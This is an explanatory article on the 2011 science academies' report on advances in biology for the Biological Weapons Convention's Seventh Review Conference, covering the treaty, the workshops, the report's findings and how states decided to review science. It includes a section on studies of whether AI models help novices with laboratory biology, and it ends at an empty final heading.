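# The 2011 science academies' report on advances in biology and the Biological Weapons Convention

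## The treaty, the two workshops and the authors of the report

The National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011) surveys recent biology for diplomats from the member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. The diplomats were due to review how the treaty was working in December 2011. Ten scientists and arms control specialists from eight countries wrote the survey. The National Research Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The survey grew out of a workshop in Beijing in late 2010, which followed a pattern that chemists had set in 2002 and life scientists had first adopted in London in 2006.

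### What the treaty bans and requires

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first disarmament treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but it did not stop countries from making and keeping them, and some countries joined with reservations that reduced their commitment to a promise not to use these weapons first. The BWC, which is about four pages long, also bans making and keeping biological weapons. By early 2011, 164 countries had joined as States Parties, which take the treaty's decisions, and another 13 had signed but not ratified it.

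Under Article I, each State Party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes, other biological agents or toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering such agents. The Fourth and Sixth Review Conferences agreed that using a biological weapon in effect violates the article, although its text does not mention use.

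Article I bans agents according to their purpose, not by a list of forbidden germs. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. For example, researchers use some bacterial toxins against cancer cells. A laboratory may keep a little of such a toxin for drug research, but a government that keeps more of it than any drug programme could use is breaching the treaty.

The rule does not go out of date. Scientists learned to splice genes between organisms at about the time the treaty entered into force, and the First Review Conference agreed that Article I already covered the results. Later conferences confirmed the same for molecular biology and genome studies, and in 2006 for all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. But applying the rule takes judgement. Somebody has to know enough current biology to say whether an organism, or an amount of it, fits the peaceful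 purpose a government gives.

Article III forbids States Parties to transfer such agents or weapons to any recipient, or to help or encourage any state or international organisation to acquire them. Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory, in practice through criminal law and rules for laboratories. Under Article VI, a State Party that finds another in breach may submit a complaint with evidence to the UN Security Council, and all States Parties must cooperate if the Council investigates. The treaty has no inspectors of its own, and talks on a protocol to verify compliance failed in 2001.

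Article X is in tension with Article III. It commits States Parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and to carrying out the treaty without hampering their economic or technological development. Much of biology is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or tool can serve peaceful and hostile ends, so one shipment of laboratory equipment can come under both articles.

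Article XII of the treaty required a conference within five years of entry into force to review how the treaty was working and consider any new science and technology relevant to it. Although the text requires only that first conference, States Parties have continued to hold Review Conferences about every five years, and they still consider new science at them.

In 2010 the treaty had no standing body to review advances in science. Before each Review Conference some governments wrote papers on science, and the treaty's UN secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, might add others. The conferences reaffirmed that Article I covers new science, but the National Research Council committee wrote that their final documents typically did not address how new developments could affect the treaty's scope. Piers Millett, an official in the secretariat, told the Beijing workshop that it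 had a staff of three. Bowman, Hughes and colleagues recorded this in *Trends in Science and Technology* (2011), the published summary of the workshop's talks.

### Bergen and London

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a separate treaty, was better equipped because it has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a formal Scientific Advisory Board. Even so, as the treaty's first Review Conference approached, the board and the OPCW's staff wanted to hear from outside chemists, so the OPCW asked the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry to organise a workshop. According to the National Research Council committee, this was the first time an independent scientific organisation had been invited to contribute directly to an arms control review conference.

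The chemists met in Bergen, Norway, in July 2002. The 79 participants came from 34 countries and included several members of the advisory board and some government technical experts. They discussed advances that might be misused and advances that could help put the treaty into practice, such as better methods of chemical analysis. The union had no staff to support the meeting, so the US National Academy of Sciences acted as secretariat and shared the cost with private foundations. The workshop's report went to all States Parties later that year.

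For biology, the scientific organisations took the initiative themselves. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy, hosted a workshop in London on 4–6 September 2006, two months before the Sixth Review Conference. The Society was the lead organiser, working with the International Council for Science (ICSU), the parent body of the international scientific unions, and IAP, a global network of science academies. The US National Academy of Sciences helped with the planning. Roderick Flower, a pharmacologist at Queen Mary University of London who then headed the Royal Society's committee on international security, chaired the workshop. Eighty-four scientific and policy experts from 23 countries attended.

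In the statement from the meeting, the Royal Society's *Scientific and technological developments relevant to the Biological & Toxin Weapons Convention* (2006), they warned above all that technology was moving too fast for a review every five years. They asked for ways in which scientists could contribute regular advice to the treaty process, and suggested exploring options such as independent scientific advisory panels and special meetings on scientific subjects. In the meantime, governments could consult their own scientists before BWC meetings and include some in their delegations.

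Several other conclusions affect how broad any such review would have to be. Breakthroughs could now come from many countries, and nobody could predict them in detail. Falling costs and skill requirements were bringing the means to make and use biological weapons within reach of small non-state groups. Fields outside classical biology were also relevant, especially to delivery. The experts thought that Article I covered every misuse they had discussed, and they wanted the Review Conference to reaffirm this. They also thought that national regulation and awareness of the treaty could reduce the risk of misuse but not remove it, and that over-regulation would deprive people of real benefits. Restricting the flow of scientific information, they concluded, was very unlikely to prevent misuse and might even encourage it.

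The London experts urged the Review Conference to call on all States Parties to adopt suitable controls. The Royal Society's flyer, *Recommendations of the RS-IAP-ICSU International Workshop on Science & Technology Developments* (2006), invited delegates to hear this advice at a lunchtime seminar in Geneva that November. It is not entirely clear who endorsed the advice, because the Royal Society presented the statement as the key points of a meeting, and not necessarily as its own view or that of its two partners.

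### Beijing

A second chemists' workshop followed in Zagreb in 2007. The life scientists met again from 31 October to 3 November 2010, at the Institute of Biophysics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Almost 80 people from 28 countries and several international organisations attended.

A different group from the one in London convened the second workshop: IAP, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the US National Research Council, the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (IUBMB) and the International Union of Microbiological Societies (IUMS). The National Research Council appointed a committee, again chaired by Flower, which planned the workshop with the other partners and then wrote the report. Its members worked in Brazil, Britain, China, France, Poland, South Africa, Uganda and the United States.

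The Royal Society and ICSU both had ties to the Beijing meeting, but neither convened it. ICSU was the parent body of the life science unions. The Royal Society's links were mostly personal. Flower brought his experience of the London workshop, and in his preface for the National Research Council he thanked Neil Davison of the Royal Society's staff among those who had helped with the practical work, taken notes at sessions and contributed ideas for the final report. Another Royal Society employee, James Meadway, gave a talk on how the internet was changing science. Royal Society staff also helped prepare the summary of the talks.

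The National Research Council committee chose subjects and speakers based on its members' knowledge, advice from other scientists, and consultations with experts in governments and international bodies who worked on the BWC and on biological and chemical disarmament more broadly. It also added updates on subjects from the earlier workshops. The committee did not claim that the result was complete and called it a selection and a snapshot.

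*Background information on scientific and technological developments* (2010), a paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit for that December's meeting of States Parties, gives the programme day by day. The first day was about possible misuse. Speakers covered the design and production of biological materials, including the computer analysis of biological data, synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with new properties), the use of modified plants and animals to make drugs, and neuroscience. They then discussed aerosols and very small structures that carry drugs into the body. The second day was about protection: sensors, forensic methods for tracing a microbe's origin, vaccines, the monitoring of new infections, and crop security. The day's last session covered communication among scientists and how to convey risk. On the final morning, participants discussed how to improve scientific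 input into the BWC, a subject outside the committee's formal mandate.

Flower had learned in London that it worked well to ask researchers about the state of their science first and discuss what it meant for the treaty afterwards. The organisers therefore asked speakers to concentrate on the science and left most of the implications to breakout groups of about 20 people that mixed researchers with policy and technical experts. Etienne de Villiers, who works on livestock disease in Kenya, showed why such an arrangement was necessary when he began the first scientific talk by saying that he had never considered the use of his research for offensive weapons.

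All the groups worked from common sets of questions. On misuse, the organisers asked which developments of the past five years mattered most and which were likely in the next five. They also asked whether these would change the concepts, materials or delivery methods behind biological weapons, how anyone could tell, and what technical hurdles remained before a development should cause concern. On the second day, they asked similar questions about defences, and what gaps there were to fill. Both sets ended with a question about how to track such developments in future. The question about hurdles was probably the most useful, because participants had to separate what a technique might one day allow from what it could do in 2010.

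### The two documents of 2011 and the claim to independence

Two easily confused publications came out of the Beijing workshop. The first is the summary by Bowman, Hughes and colleagues, which appeared in time for the April 2011 meeting that prepared the Review Conference. Its five authors were four members of the National Research Council's staff and James Revill of the University of Sussex. It covers the talks to the full workshop and only a little of the discussion that followed. It leaves out the breakout groups because the organisers were saving those for the committee. Bowman and colleagues noted that their text did not necessarily reflect the views of the committee or of the National Research Council, so a statement in the summary is normally one speaker's view, as the rapporteurs understood it.

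*Life Sciences and Related Fields*, the final report, is the committee's own work. It draws on the talks, the breakout groups, the members' expertise and further research. The same staff helped to draft it, but the findings are the consensus of the ten members, who share responsibility for them with the National Research Council. Of the two documents, only this one gives the scientists' joint conclusions about the pace and spread of biology.

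The National Research Council committee's statement of task allowed it to make findings about the state of the science and to explore what they might mean for the BWC, but not to recommend any action. The committee explained that the choice of action belonged to the States Parties, who had to weigh much besides science. This was a narrower role than the London experts had taken. The committee still came close to making a recommendation when it told the Review Conference what "the most effective starting point" for a discussion of scientific advice would be.

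The committee offered its report as an independent contribution from the world's scientists. The word "independent" needs some care, because three governments that would negotiate at the Review Conference helped to pay for the report through official bodies. The funders included the US State Department, the US National Institutes of Health, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Britain's Global Partnership Programme and the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, along with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, IAP and the US National Academies. Representatives of the State Department, the Pentagon agency and the British programme also gave welcoming remarks, and Bowman and colleagues listed seven participants from China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

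External review offered limited protection. Eight outside experts read a draft of the final report, including Millett of the Implementation Support Unit and a scientist from Australia's defence research organisation. Four had attended the workshop. The National Research Council did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the last draft. Three people reviewed the summary. One of them, Lorna Miller of Britain's defence laboratory, had spoken in Beijing for the British funder. Another, Kathryn Nixdorff of Darmstadt University of Technology, had also given a talk there and later reviewed the final report.

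None of this shows that a government shaped the findings. The funders had no formal say over the text, the committee was international and worked by consensus, and a report without recommendations gave officials little to lobby for. Any government influence more likely came earlier, when the committee consulted official experts about which subjects to cover. The report was independent in the sense that scientists wrote it and were responsible for it, but governments were involved in the process. That was hard to avoid, since, according to the National Research Council committee, all four workshops from Bergen to Beijing had trouble finding money and staff in time.

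## What the report found about the pace and spread of biology

In its first finding, the National Research Council committee reported rapid advances on many fronts in biology but could identify no discovery since 2006 that had fundamentally changed research in the life sciences. The fastest progress was in what the committee called enabling technologies: computers, the internet and automated laboratory equipment that processes many samples at once. These tools let biologists collect far more data and share it more easily, but they were still doing the same kind of research. The report's chapter on tracking new science, the National Academies' *Monitoring and Assessing Trends in Science and Technology*, gives the polymerase chain reaction as an older example of a real breakthrough. This method from the 1980s copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times over. Before it, researchers could hardly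 study a single gene because any sample held so little of it.

Finding I was soon out of date, because in 2012 researchers turned CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, into a cheap and precise way of editing genes. The committee had warned, though, that some major advances would be surprises.

### Reading DNA and designing organisms

By 2011 sequencing cost about $0.10 per million bases (the chemical letters of DNA), and a whole human genome cost under $10,000. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, but laboratories typically read each part about 30 times because the machines read DNA in short, sometimes faulty fragments. At that price, reading 90 billion bases cost about $9,000. Since 2008 the cost of sequencing had fallen faster than the cost of computing power, and the National Research Council committee thought a $1,000 genome might not be far off. By the mid-2020s, manufacturers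 were advertising genomes for $200 or less in materials.

Sequencing capacity also grew. The leading machine of 2010 could read 25 billion bases a day, or one human genome in under four days. The Chinese sequencing centre BGI had 137 of them, enough for roughly 14,000 genomes a year running continuously. Laboratories worldwide had completed only about 2,700 human genomes by October 2010.

Researchers had also learned to synthesize DNA on a large scale. In 2010 a team built the complete genome of a bacterium and put it into a cell whose own genetic material they had removed. The cell grew and reproduced. The committee called this a milestone, but noted that the team had not made an organism from scratch, because the membrane and internal machinery came from an existing cell.

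Predicting what a genome will do is much harder than writing one. Andrew Pitt of the University of Glasgow described to the Beijing workshop a mathematical model of one signalling pathway, the chain of reactions through which a cell responds to a particular growth factor. The model needed equations for 322 components and 211 reactions. A cell runs many such pathways at once, and they interfere with one another. Mutations and random variation add uncertainty. Biological parts often don't work the same way in a new setting, as standard engineering parts usually do.

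The committee therefore expected complexity to remain a barrier for the foreseeable future, and thought designing an organism from scratch would not be possible for years. Faster computers would help, but researchers might also need new mathematics to describe systems that do not respond the same way each time. The committee also thought creating a new pathogen with chosen properties would still take significant time and effort.

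Although complexity makes it hard to get an intended result, it is an unreliable safeguard because it does not prevent dangerous accidents. In a well-known case from 2001, researchers trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice unintentionally made a virus that was lethal to the animals.

### Faster production in smaller facilities

Many vaccines and drugs are proteins that living cells produce. In 2008 a team reported making an experimental influenza vaccine in tobacco plants 18 days after starting from the DNA sequence for one of the virus's proteins. Manufacturers who use chicken eggs need months. This comparison somewhat overstates the plants' advantage, because the 18 days yielded material for tests in mice, and a vaccine for people must go through clinical trials however it is made. Drug companies had invested heavily in other production methods and had little reason to switch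 for their major products.

The Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2015), an account of a workshop that the academies held in Warsaw to update their advice, describes the steps that took time in developing a later vaccine. On 31 March 2013 Chinese health officials reported human infections with a new bird flu and posted its genetic sequences. The drug company Novartis and its partners had the first signs of a working vaccine virus within a week, but they did not start producing material for clinical trials until 13 June. In between, they purified and tested the virus, waited a week for it to reach Germany and clear customs, and obtained a safety ruling from the German authorities.

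Smaller equipment makes oversight harder. By 2011 laboratories could buy benchtop bioreactors, vessels for growing cells that hold up to about 20 litres, and run several side by side instead of building one large plant. Disposable versions made it easier to change products. Anyone who searches for a weapons programme by looking for industrial fermentation tanks could miss such a site. Small facilities have limits, since adjusting a production process can take months and enlarging it is not always easy. Still, the National Research Council committee concluded that governments could no longer assume that relevant production sites were all large, fixed plants. This bears directly on national controls under Article IV, but the committee did not explain how a government could find the small sites.

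### The spread of research and the question of skill

Research capacity was also spreading between countries. Asia's share of the world's scientific articles rose from 14 to 23 percent in little more than a decade, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from 69 percent in 1995 to 59 percent in 2008. The National Research Council committee emphasized cooperation among developing countries. For example, Cuban and Brazilian institutes together produced about 19 million doses of a meningitis vaccine for four African countries between 2007 and 2009, at well below the international price. Access was still uneven. Many African universities had frequent power cuts and slow internet connections, and most direct suppliers of laboratory materials were in Europe, North America and parts of Asia.

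The committee saw little hope of reversing this spread and many reasons to welcome it. But the spread undermines any policy that relies on keeping knowledge and equipment from people who might misuse them, which makes Article III harder to carry out.

Biology was also spreading beyond universities and companies. Suppliers sold kits with ready-made ingredients and step-by-step instructions, and amateurs had opened community laboratories in several cities. In 2010, 130 teams entered iGEM, a competition in which students build biological systems from standard pieces of DNA. iGEM's organisers required teams to answer safety questions, and the FBI held meetings with American amateurs.

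Tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down, partly determines whether this brings biological weapons within reach of more people. The evidence that it limits misuse came mainly from case studies. After scientists reported in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, security experts feared that others would copy the method. A later study concluded that they could not do so without tacit knowledge. Historians of the Soviet weapons programme found that the success of its facilities varied with their organisation and research culture. These studies show that skill mattered to professionals in the past, but not how quickly it could spread. Research on biotechnology companies suggested that it does spread, since star scientists became less important to their firms as knowledge of the field became more common.

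Kits and online teaching also seemed to reduce the skill that laboratory work required, a trend some writers called the "de-skilling" of biology. One video journal showed techniques that students had previously learned by watching an expert in person. But a kit helps mainly with the steps its maker foresaw, and a user without deeper understanding may not know what to do when an experiment fails. The National Academies committee said it did not know how much these products reduced the need for expertise, and it named the question as a subject for further study. That was reasonable, because it had case studies on one side and a list of new products on the other, but no measurement of how much the products helped.

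AI has since made the question more pressing, because a beginner can now ask a chatbot for help at every step. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a written test does not show whether a beginner can do the lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.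 The models ran without their usual safety filters. Participants were trained in safety and in using AI, but received no laboratory instruction.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. AI may have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a later pooled analysis estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4 times, though the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit. Because only nine people finished, the result is evidence against a very large effect but doesn't show whether there was a moderate one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, which suggests that the committee was right to take online video seriously.

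The low success rates do not prove that a lack of practical skill stopped the participants. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined their conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently.

AI already makes a large difference on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group.

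Some biosecurity specialists think tacit knowledge was never much of a safeguard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Automation could also reduce the skill users need. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory in which AI agents plan and run DNA experiments in response to plain-language requests. However, Turner (2026) pointed out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the system, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Skill probably still matters, but there is less reason to rely on it as a safeguard than there was in 2011.

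### Convergence with chemistry

The committee's third finding was about convergence, the merging of biology with chemistry, engineering, computing and other fields. The overlap with chemistry raised the most direct questions for arms control. Chemists could increasingly make biological molecules without using a living organism, and biologists could make chemicals in living cells. For example, one team had engineered yeast to produce an ingredient for a malaria drug.

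Both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention cover toxins, which are chemicals made by living things. The chemical treaty lists two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, which governments must declare and which are subject to verification, but the BWC has no such procedure. For a new substance on the border between biology and chemistry, it could therefore matter a good deal which treaty's rules governments apply in practice.

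The National Research Council committee also discussed bioregulators, molecules such as hormones that control bodily functions and act at low doses. It thought gaps in scientific understanding and other practical obstacles might limit their misuse for now. Neuroscience raised related questions about drugs that affect mood or alertness, including their use by soldiers and police, but few of these applications seemed imminent. The committee did not decide whether the treaties needed to adapt. It said people first had to understand the effects of convergence better.

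### Disease surveillance and forensics

Many of the same advances help to protect people from disease. Health services respond to natural and deliberate outbreaks in much the same way, so preparing better for one also helps them prepare for the other. The committee found notable progress in biosensors, devices that detect particular molecules or microbes, especially those for use by individuals. No single device suited every purpose. More sensitive sensors tend to raise more false alarms, and a sensor that detects genetic material may react to harmless dead bacteria.

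Sensors are also of little use unless somebody acts on the results. One participant in Beijing said that "surveillance without response is nothing but the quantification of misery". The National Research Council committee therefore treated sensors, monitoring of outbreaks, laboratory work and vaccine research as parts of one system. It saw the spread of research capacity as an advantage here, because more countries could contribute to such a system and help their neighbours build one. Some critics, however, objected to drawing the World Health Organization into security matters.

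Microbial forensics, the tracing of a microbe to its source, could support an investigation under Article VI. The field had grown out of the inquiry into the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001, but Randall Murch of Virginia Tech told the workshop that many of the tools from that inquiry were unique to the case. Investigators lacked common standards and did not even have an agreed way to store samples. The committee thought that scientists from many countries should develop the methods together, because any accusation of using biological weapons would be controversial.

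By 2015, a portable sequencer used during the Ebola epidemic had given the authorities in Guinea important information within 48 hours, without any samples leaving the country. But the Royal Society also noted that gene editing often leaves no recognisable trace, which makes it harder to tell an altered microbe from a natural one.

### What the findings meant for the treaty

The committee's first conclusion was that none of the trends it surveyed fell outside Article I, as the London workshop had found in 2006. Under the general purpose criterion, the article covers any new microbe that somebody makes for a weapon, no matter how dangerous or easy to make. The conclusion therefore does not show that governments could detect or prevent a violation.

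In Conclusion 2, the committee wrote that developments in biology would affect every major article of the treaty, for better and for worse. For example, smaller production sites make national controls harder to enforce, while better forensics helps investigators and cheaper vaccines help countries that are attacked.

In Conclusion 3 the committee expected the pace, spread and convergence of biology to continue, but it declined to predict particular developments. It suggested watching what drives a field and what holds it back. Companies pay for research with a large potential market, such as drug delivery and medical sensors. Vaccines against rare diseases depend much more on governments, and by one estimate the United States had spent $19 billion on biodefence research. Obstacles deserve the same attention because progress can be very fast once researchers overcome them. The committee's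 examples of obstacles included inaccurate models of living systems and the difficulty of getting drugs to the right cells. The advice was sensible, but it would not necessarily have helped anyone foresee CRISPR, which came from basic research on bacteria.

The academies checked these conclusions at a workshop in Warsaw in September 2015, which 72 delegates from 30 countries attended. Flower again chaired the project. The delegates also found no concrete example of a development outside the treaty, but they could imagine difficult future cases, such as weapons that are neither clearly chemical nor clearly biological, or non-living materials that imitate biological functions. A ban based on purpose might not settle these cases, because Article I applies only to biological agents and toxins and the means of delivering them.

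The delegates were much more worried than the 2011 committee about how easily someone could obtain a weapon. The Royal Society's news release, *Developments in science and technology* (2015), said that technological barriers to acquiring and using biological weapons had been "significantly eroded" since 2011. The full text says "conspicuously eroded" and adds that new science could make almost every step of a weapons programme easier. It also says that researchers had by then produced novel pathogens, so complexity was proving less of an obstacle than the committee had expected, at least for modifying existing organisms.

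The Royal Society qualified this judgement. Many of the new techniques were expensive and complicated, and using them for a weapon would probably take the resources of a state, which suggests that the barriers had fallen mainly for governments. But in the same document, the Royal Society predicted that the number of laboratories able to make gene drives, which use CRISPR to spread a genetic change through a wild population, would grow from a handful to hundreds or even thousands within a few years.

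The 2015 text also carries less authority than the 2011 report because it records a discussion and, unlike the 2011 findings, does not necessarily represent a consensus. Neither group measured the barriers it described, so it is hard to know how much of the change in tone came from new science and how much from different people making the judgement.

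## How to review science under the treaty, and what states decided in 2011

Before 2011, governments brought papers on new science to the Review Conferences but did little to examine them together. McLeish found in *Implications of Bioscience and Technology Advances for the BTWC* (2011) that most of the papers listed advances under technical headings. The conferences do not appear to have set aside time to discuss the papers. Governments also tended to miss new uses of older tools, such as the internet and large databases, because they concentrated on the newest science. The National Academies committee discussed in its last chapter how scientists could help the States Parties review new science better.

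### A standing board or looser groups

The most formal option was a scientific advisory board like the one that serves the Chemical Weapons Convention. The head of the OPCW, that treaty's agency, appoints the members under rules on rotation and geographical balance and gives the board formal tasks. The board works through regular meetings and temporary working groups, which must also report formally. With such a board, the same people follow the science from year to year and are required to answer the agency's questions.

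The National Academies committee saw two drawbacks to a board: it needs a secretariat to support it, and it can become politicised. The first was a serious problem for a treaty with a staff of three. The committee did not explain how a board becomes politicised, but governments may well care whose scientists get the seats.

The chemical board is also an imperfect model because much of its work is about improving verification, which the BWC does not have, so a biological board would have needed a different job. Even the OPCW did not rely on its board alone, but also drew on the chemists' workshops in Bergen and Zagreb.

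The looser option was to keep asking for contributions as the need arose, or to set up semi-formal working groups with bodies such as IAP and the scientific unions. This would make it easier to find the right specialists for each question. The committee thought academies and unions had a reputation for quality and independence, and could reach working researchers, teachers, publishers and, to some extent, industry. But they had little money and few staff to spare, and the BWC was not necessarily among their priorities. The committee pointed out that a more regular arrangement would need resources, so looser groups would have needed some too. Its praise for academies and unions deserves some caution, since organisations of this kind had convened the Beijing workshop.

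Either arrangement could produce broad reviews or focused ones. A workshop like the one in Beijing covers the whole of biology but cannot go into much detail. A study of one field, such as synthetic biology or microbial forensics, can answer specific questions from governments, and the topic can change every year. However, something important could happen in a field that the year's study doesn't cover.

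The committee also considered how to present the advice to diplomats. Scientists at the London and Beijing workshops had sometimes disagreed about the state of a line of research, what was feasible, and what it meant for security. Diplomats need a simpler message, but a statement that everyone can accept may hide the disagreements diplomats most need to know about. The committee thought government technical experts could act as intermediaries between scientists and diplomats because they understand both the science and the treaty.

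### Settling the purpose first

The committee did not choose between these options. It wrote in Conclusion 4 that because scientists could advise the treaty's members in several ways, the Review Conference should start by considering what the advice was for.

The best arrangement depends on the purpose. If governments only want to know whether Article I still covers new science, a broad review every five years may be enough, since every conference that had ruled on this question had given the same answer. If they want a warning when researchers overcome a technical obstacle, somebody has to follow particular fields more closely. Another purpose, which the committee mentioned, is to help countries with few specialists take a full part in the treaty. For that, briefings and training may matter more than a board.

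A survey from the same year supports the committee's advice. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, questioned 84 people from 16 countries, including past and present delegates and scientists in relevant fields. According to McLeish, who led the project, all of them thought the existing process could be improved. Of those with BWC experience, 90 percent wanted reviews between the Review Conferences. But they disagreed about whether to study one topic a year or everything at once, and about whether government scientists or an expert body should do the work. Those who wanted outside experts tended to think the experts should track the science and leave its implications to governments.

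Many participants also thought that a technical report should not require consensus. One suggested that a group could decide by majority and let dissenters explain their disagreement in writing. The survey shows that people who agreed on more frequent review disagreed about how to design it, though it does not show what governments would have accepted.

But Conclusion 4 had a practical weakness. Some governments cared most about preventing misuse, and others about access to technology under Article X. If they had insisted on settling the purpose first, they might not have agreed on anything.

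### The report in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 5 to 22 December 2011. The conference papers already included the report's executive summary, as an annex to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (2011). Ten governments had also submitted their own accounts of new science, the same number as in 2006. Russia had contributed in 2006 but did not in 2011.

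On the opening day, the conference's president, the Dutch ambassador Paul van den IJssel, said that the background documents had no official status as an input to the conference. Pearson and Sims, in *The BTWC Seventh Review Conference*, called this unfortunate, because the treaty's members were supposed to take new science into account and the documents were central to doing so. The academies' findings had reached every delegation, but no delegation had to respond to them.

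Delegates could hear about the report at a lunchtime session on 6 December. Andrzej Górski, vice president of the Polish Academy of Sciences, also gave a statement to the conference on behalf of IAP (2011). He summarised the report's main findings and repeated that it was up to the States Parties to decide how to respond.

Górski did not mention Conclusion 4 or any of the options for regular advice in his statement. He was more direct about teaching scientists the risks of dual-use research, and quoted another academies' report that called the conference an "obvious opportunity" for governments to act on this.

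### What governments proposed

Governments already largely agreed that reviews should be more frequent. In December 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had told them that there was a pressing need for a structured, regular way to monitor advances in biology. The European Union asked the conference to consider more frequent assessments, and the United States wanted experts from outside government, including industry, to take part, according to Hart and Trapp's *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons* (2011). Some states said in the opening debate that a review every five years seemed insufficient, according to UNODA's *press releases related to the Seventh Review Conference of BWC* (2011).

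McLeish listed four proposals for regular review. India wanted an agenda item at the annual meetings, and Britain wanted a task group. Australia, Japan and New Zealand wanted a working group, and South Africa wanted a committee open to all States Parties. As McLeish described them, none was a board of appointed scientists like the OPCW's.

India's *Proposition en vue d'un examen structuré et systématique des nouvelles réalisations scientifiques* (2011) relied on existing meetings. Each year the Meeting of Experts would examine new science, with as many participants as possible from industry, universities and the scientific community. The Meeting of States Parties would then consider the results. Reports from these meetings would assess what the science meant for the treaty and make recommendations, but only the next Review Conference would make decisions. The subjects ranged from technologies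 that could be used for hostile purposes to those that could help developing countries.

Australia, Japan and New Zealand's *Proposal for the annual review of advances in science and technology* (2011) followed a week later. The three governments also wanted a review every year, but with a working group to carry it out. Australia and Japan had a wider plan for several such groups, which would exist throughout the next intersessional programme and meet at the annual Meeting of Experts.

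Supporters of working groups argued that the groups could continue between the formal meetings and take up a subject when progress became possible. Avramchev and Taleski describe this in *The Seventh Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* as a response to complaints that the existing meetings were too rigid. A working group would probably have followed the science more closely than an agenda item could, but it would have needed more time and support. Governments would have kept power over the treaty in either case.

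China submitted a review of the science itself, which the BWC Implementation Support Unit published with the other national submissions. It covered synthetic biology, the study of genomes, drug delivery and microbial forensics, and ended with general proposals for stronger multilateral action, tighter laboratory safety rules, training for scientists and more international cooperation. China did not propose a review body or a timetable in this paper, although in 2010 it had joined Canada and the Implementation Support Unit in a paper that the National Academies committee cited as an example of interest in a more systematic process.

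The national submissions also show why collecting papers is a poor substitute for a review. China wrote that some small research groups and even individuals could already make some of the deadliest known viruses. Germany, in the same document, argued that misusing public genetic data took expertise, money and time, so states were more likely to do it than non-state groups. The academies' committee had said it did not know how far a lack of skill still prevented misuse. Governments had conflicting judgements on one of the most important questions about biological weapons, and no procedure for working out which had better support.

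### The decision

On 22 December the conference adopted the United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011). The document made the review of science and technology a standing agenda item at both annual meetings from 2012 to 2015, but did not create an advisory board or a working group.

The agreed list of subjects closely follows India's paper, with some revealing changes:

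| India's proposal, October 2011 | Decision, December 2011 |
|---|---|
| Developments with possible hostile uses | Kept |
| Developments of particular concern for bioterrorism | Left out |
| Developments that help against pandemic disease | Widened to any with potential benefits for the treaty |
| Developments of particular benefit to developing countries | Left out of the science item |
| New risks from dual-use research | Replaced by possible measures to strengthen national risk management |
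| Voluntary codes of conduct | Kept |
| Ways to communicate risks and benefits | Replaced by education and awareness-raising |
| Developments in four international bodies for human, animal and plant health and food | Kept, with the OPCW added |
| Reports with an assessment and recommendations | Replaced by factual reports |

Alongside a broad review of science, the States Parties chose a specific topic for each year from 2012 to 2015. They would discuss enabling technologies, such as fast DNA sequencing and computer analysis, in 2012, and disease surveillance, detection and diagnosis in 2013. The topic for 2014 was how microbes and toxins cause disease, and the topic for 2015 was the production, dispersal and delivery of biological agents and toxins.

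The change to factual reports mattered most. India had wanted the annual meetings to judge what new science meant for the treaty and recommend a response. Under the decision, the experts would only report on their discussions. Both meetings needed consensus for any conclusion, so a single government could keep out a judgement it disliked. This was close to the opposite of what many participants in the Harvard Sussex survey had advised. The Eighth Review Conference would decide on any further action.

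States also had little time to review science. Their ten meeting days a year had to cover science, two other standing items (cooperation and national implementation), and one further topic. An equal split would have left science little more than a day at each five-day meeting.

The conference also set up a sponsorship programme, funded by voluntary contributions, to help developing countries attend the annual meetings, with priority for those that had not been able to send experts regularly. This partly served the purpose that the academies' committee had mentioned.

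### Money and consensus

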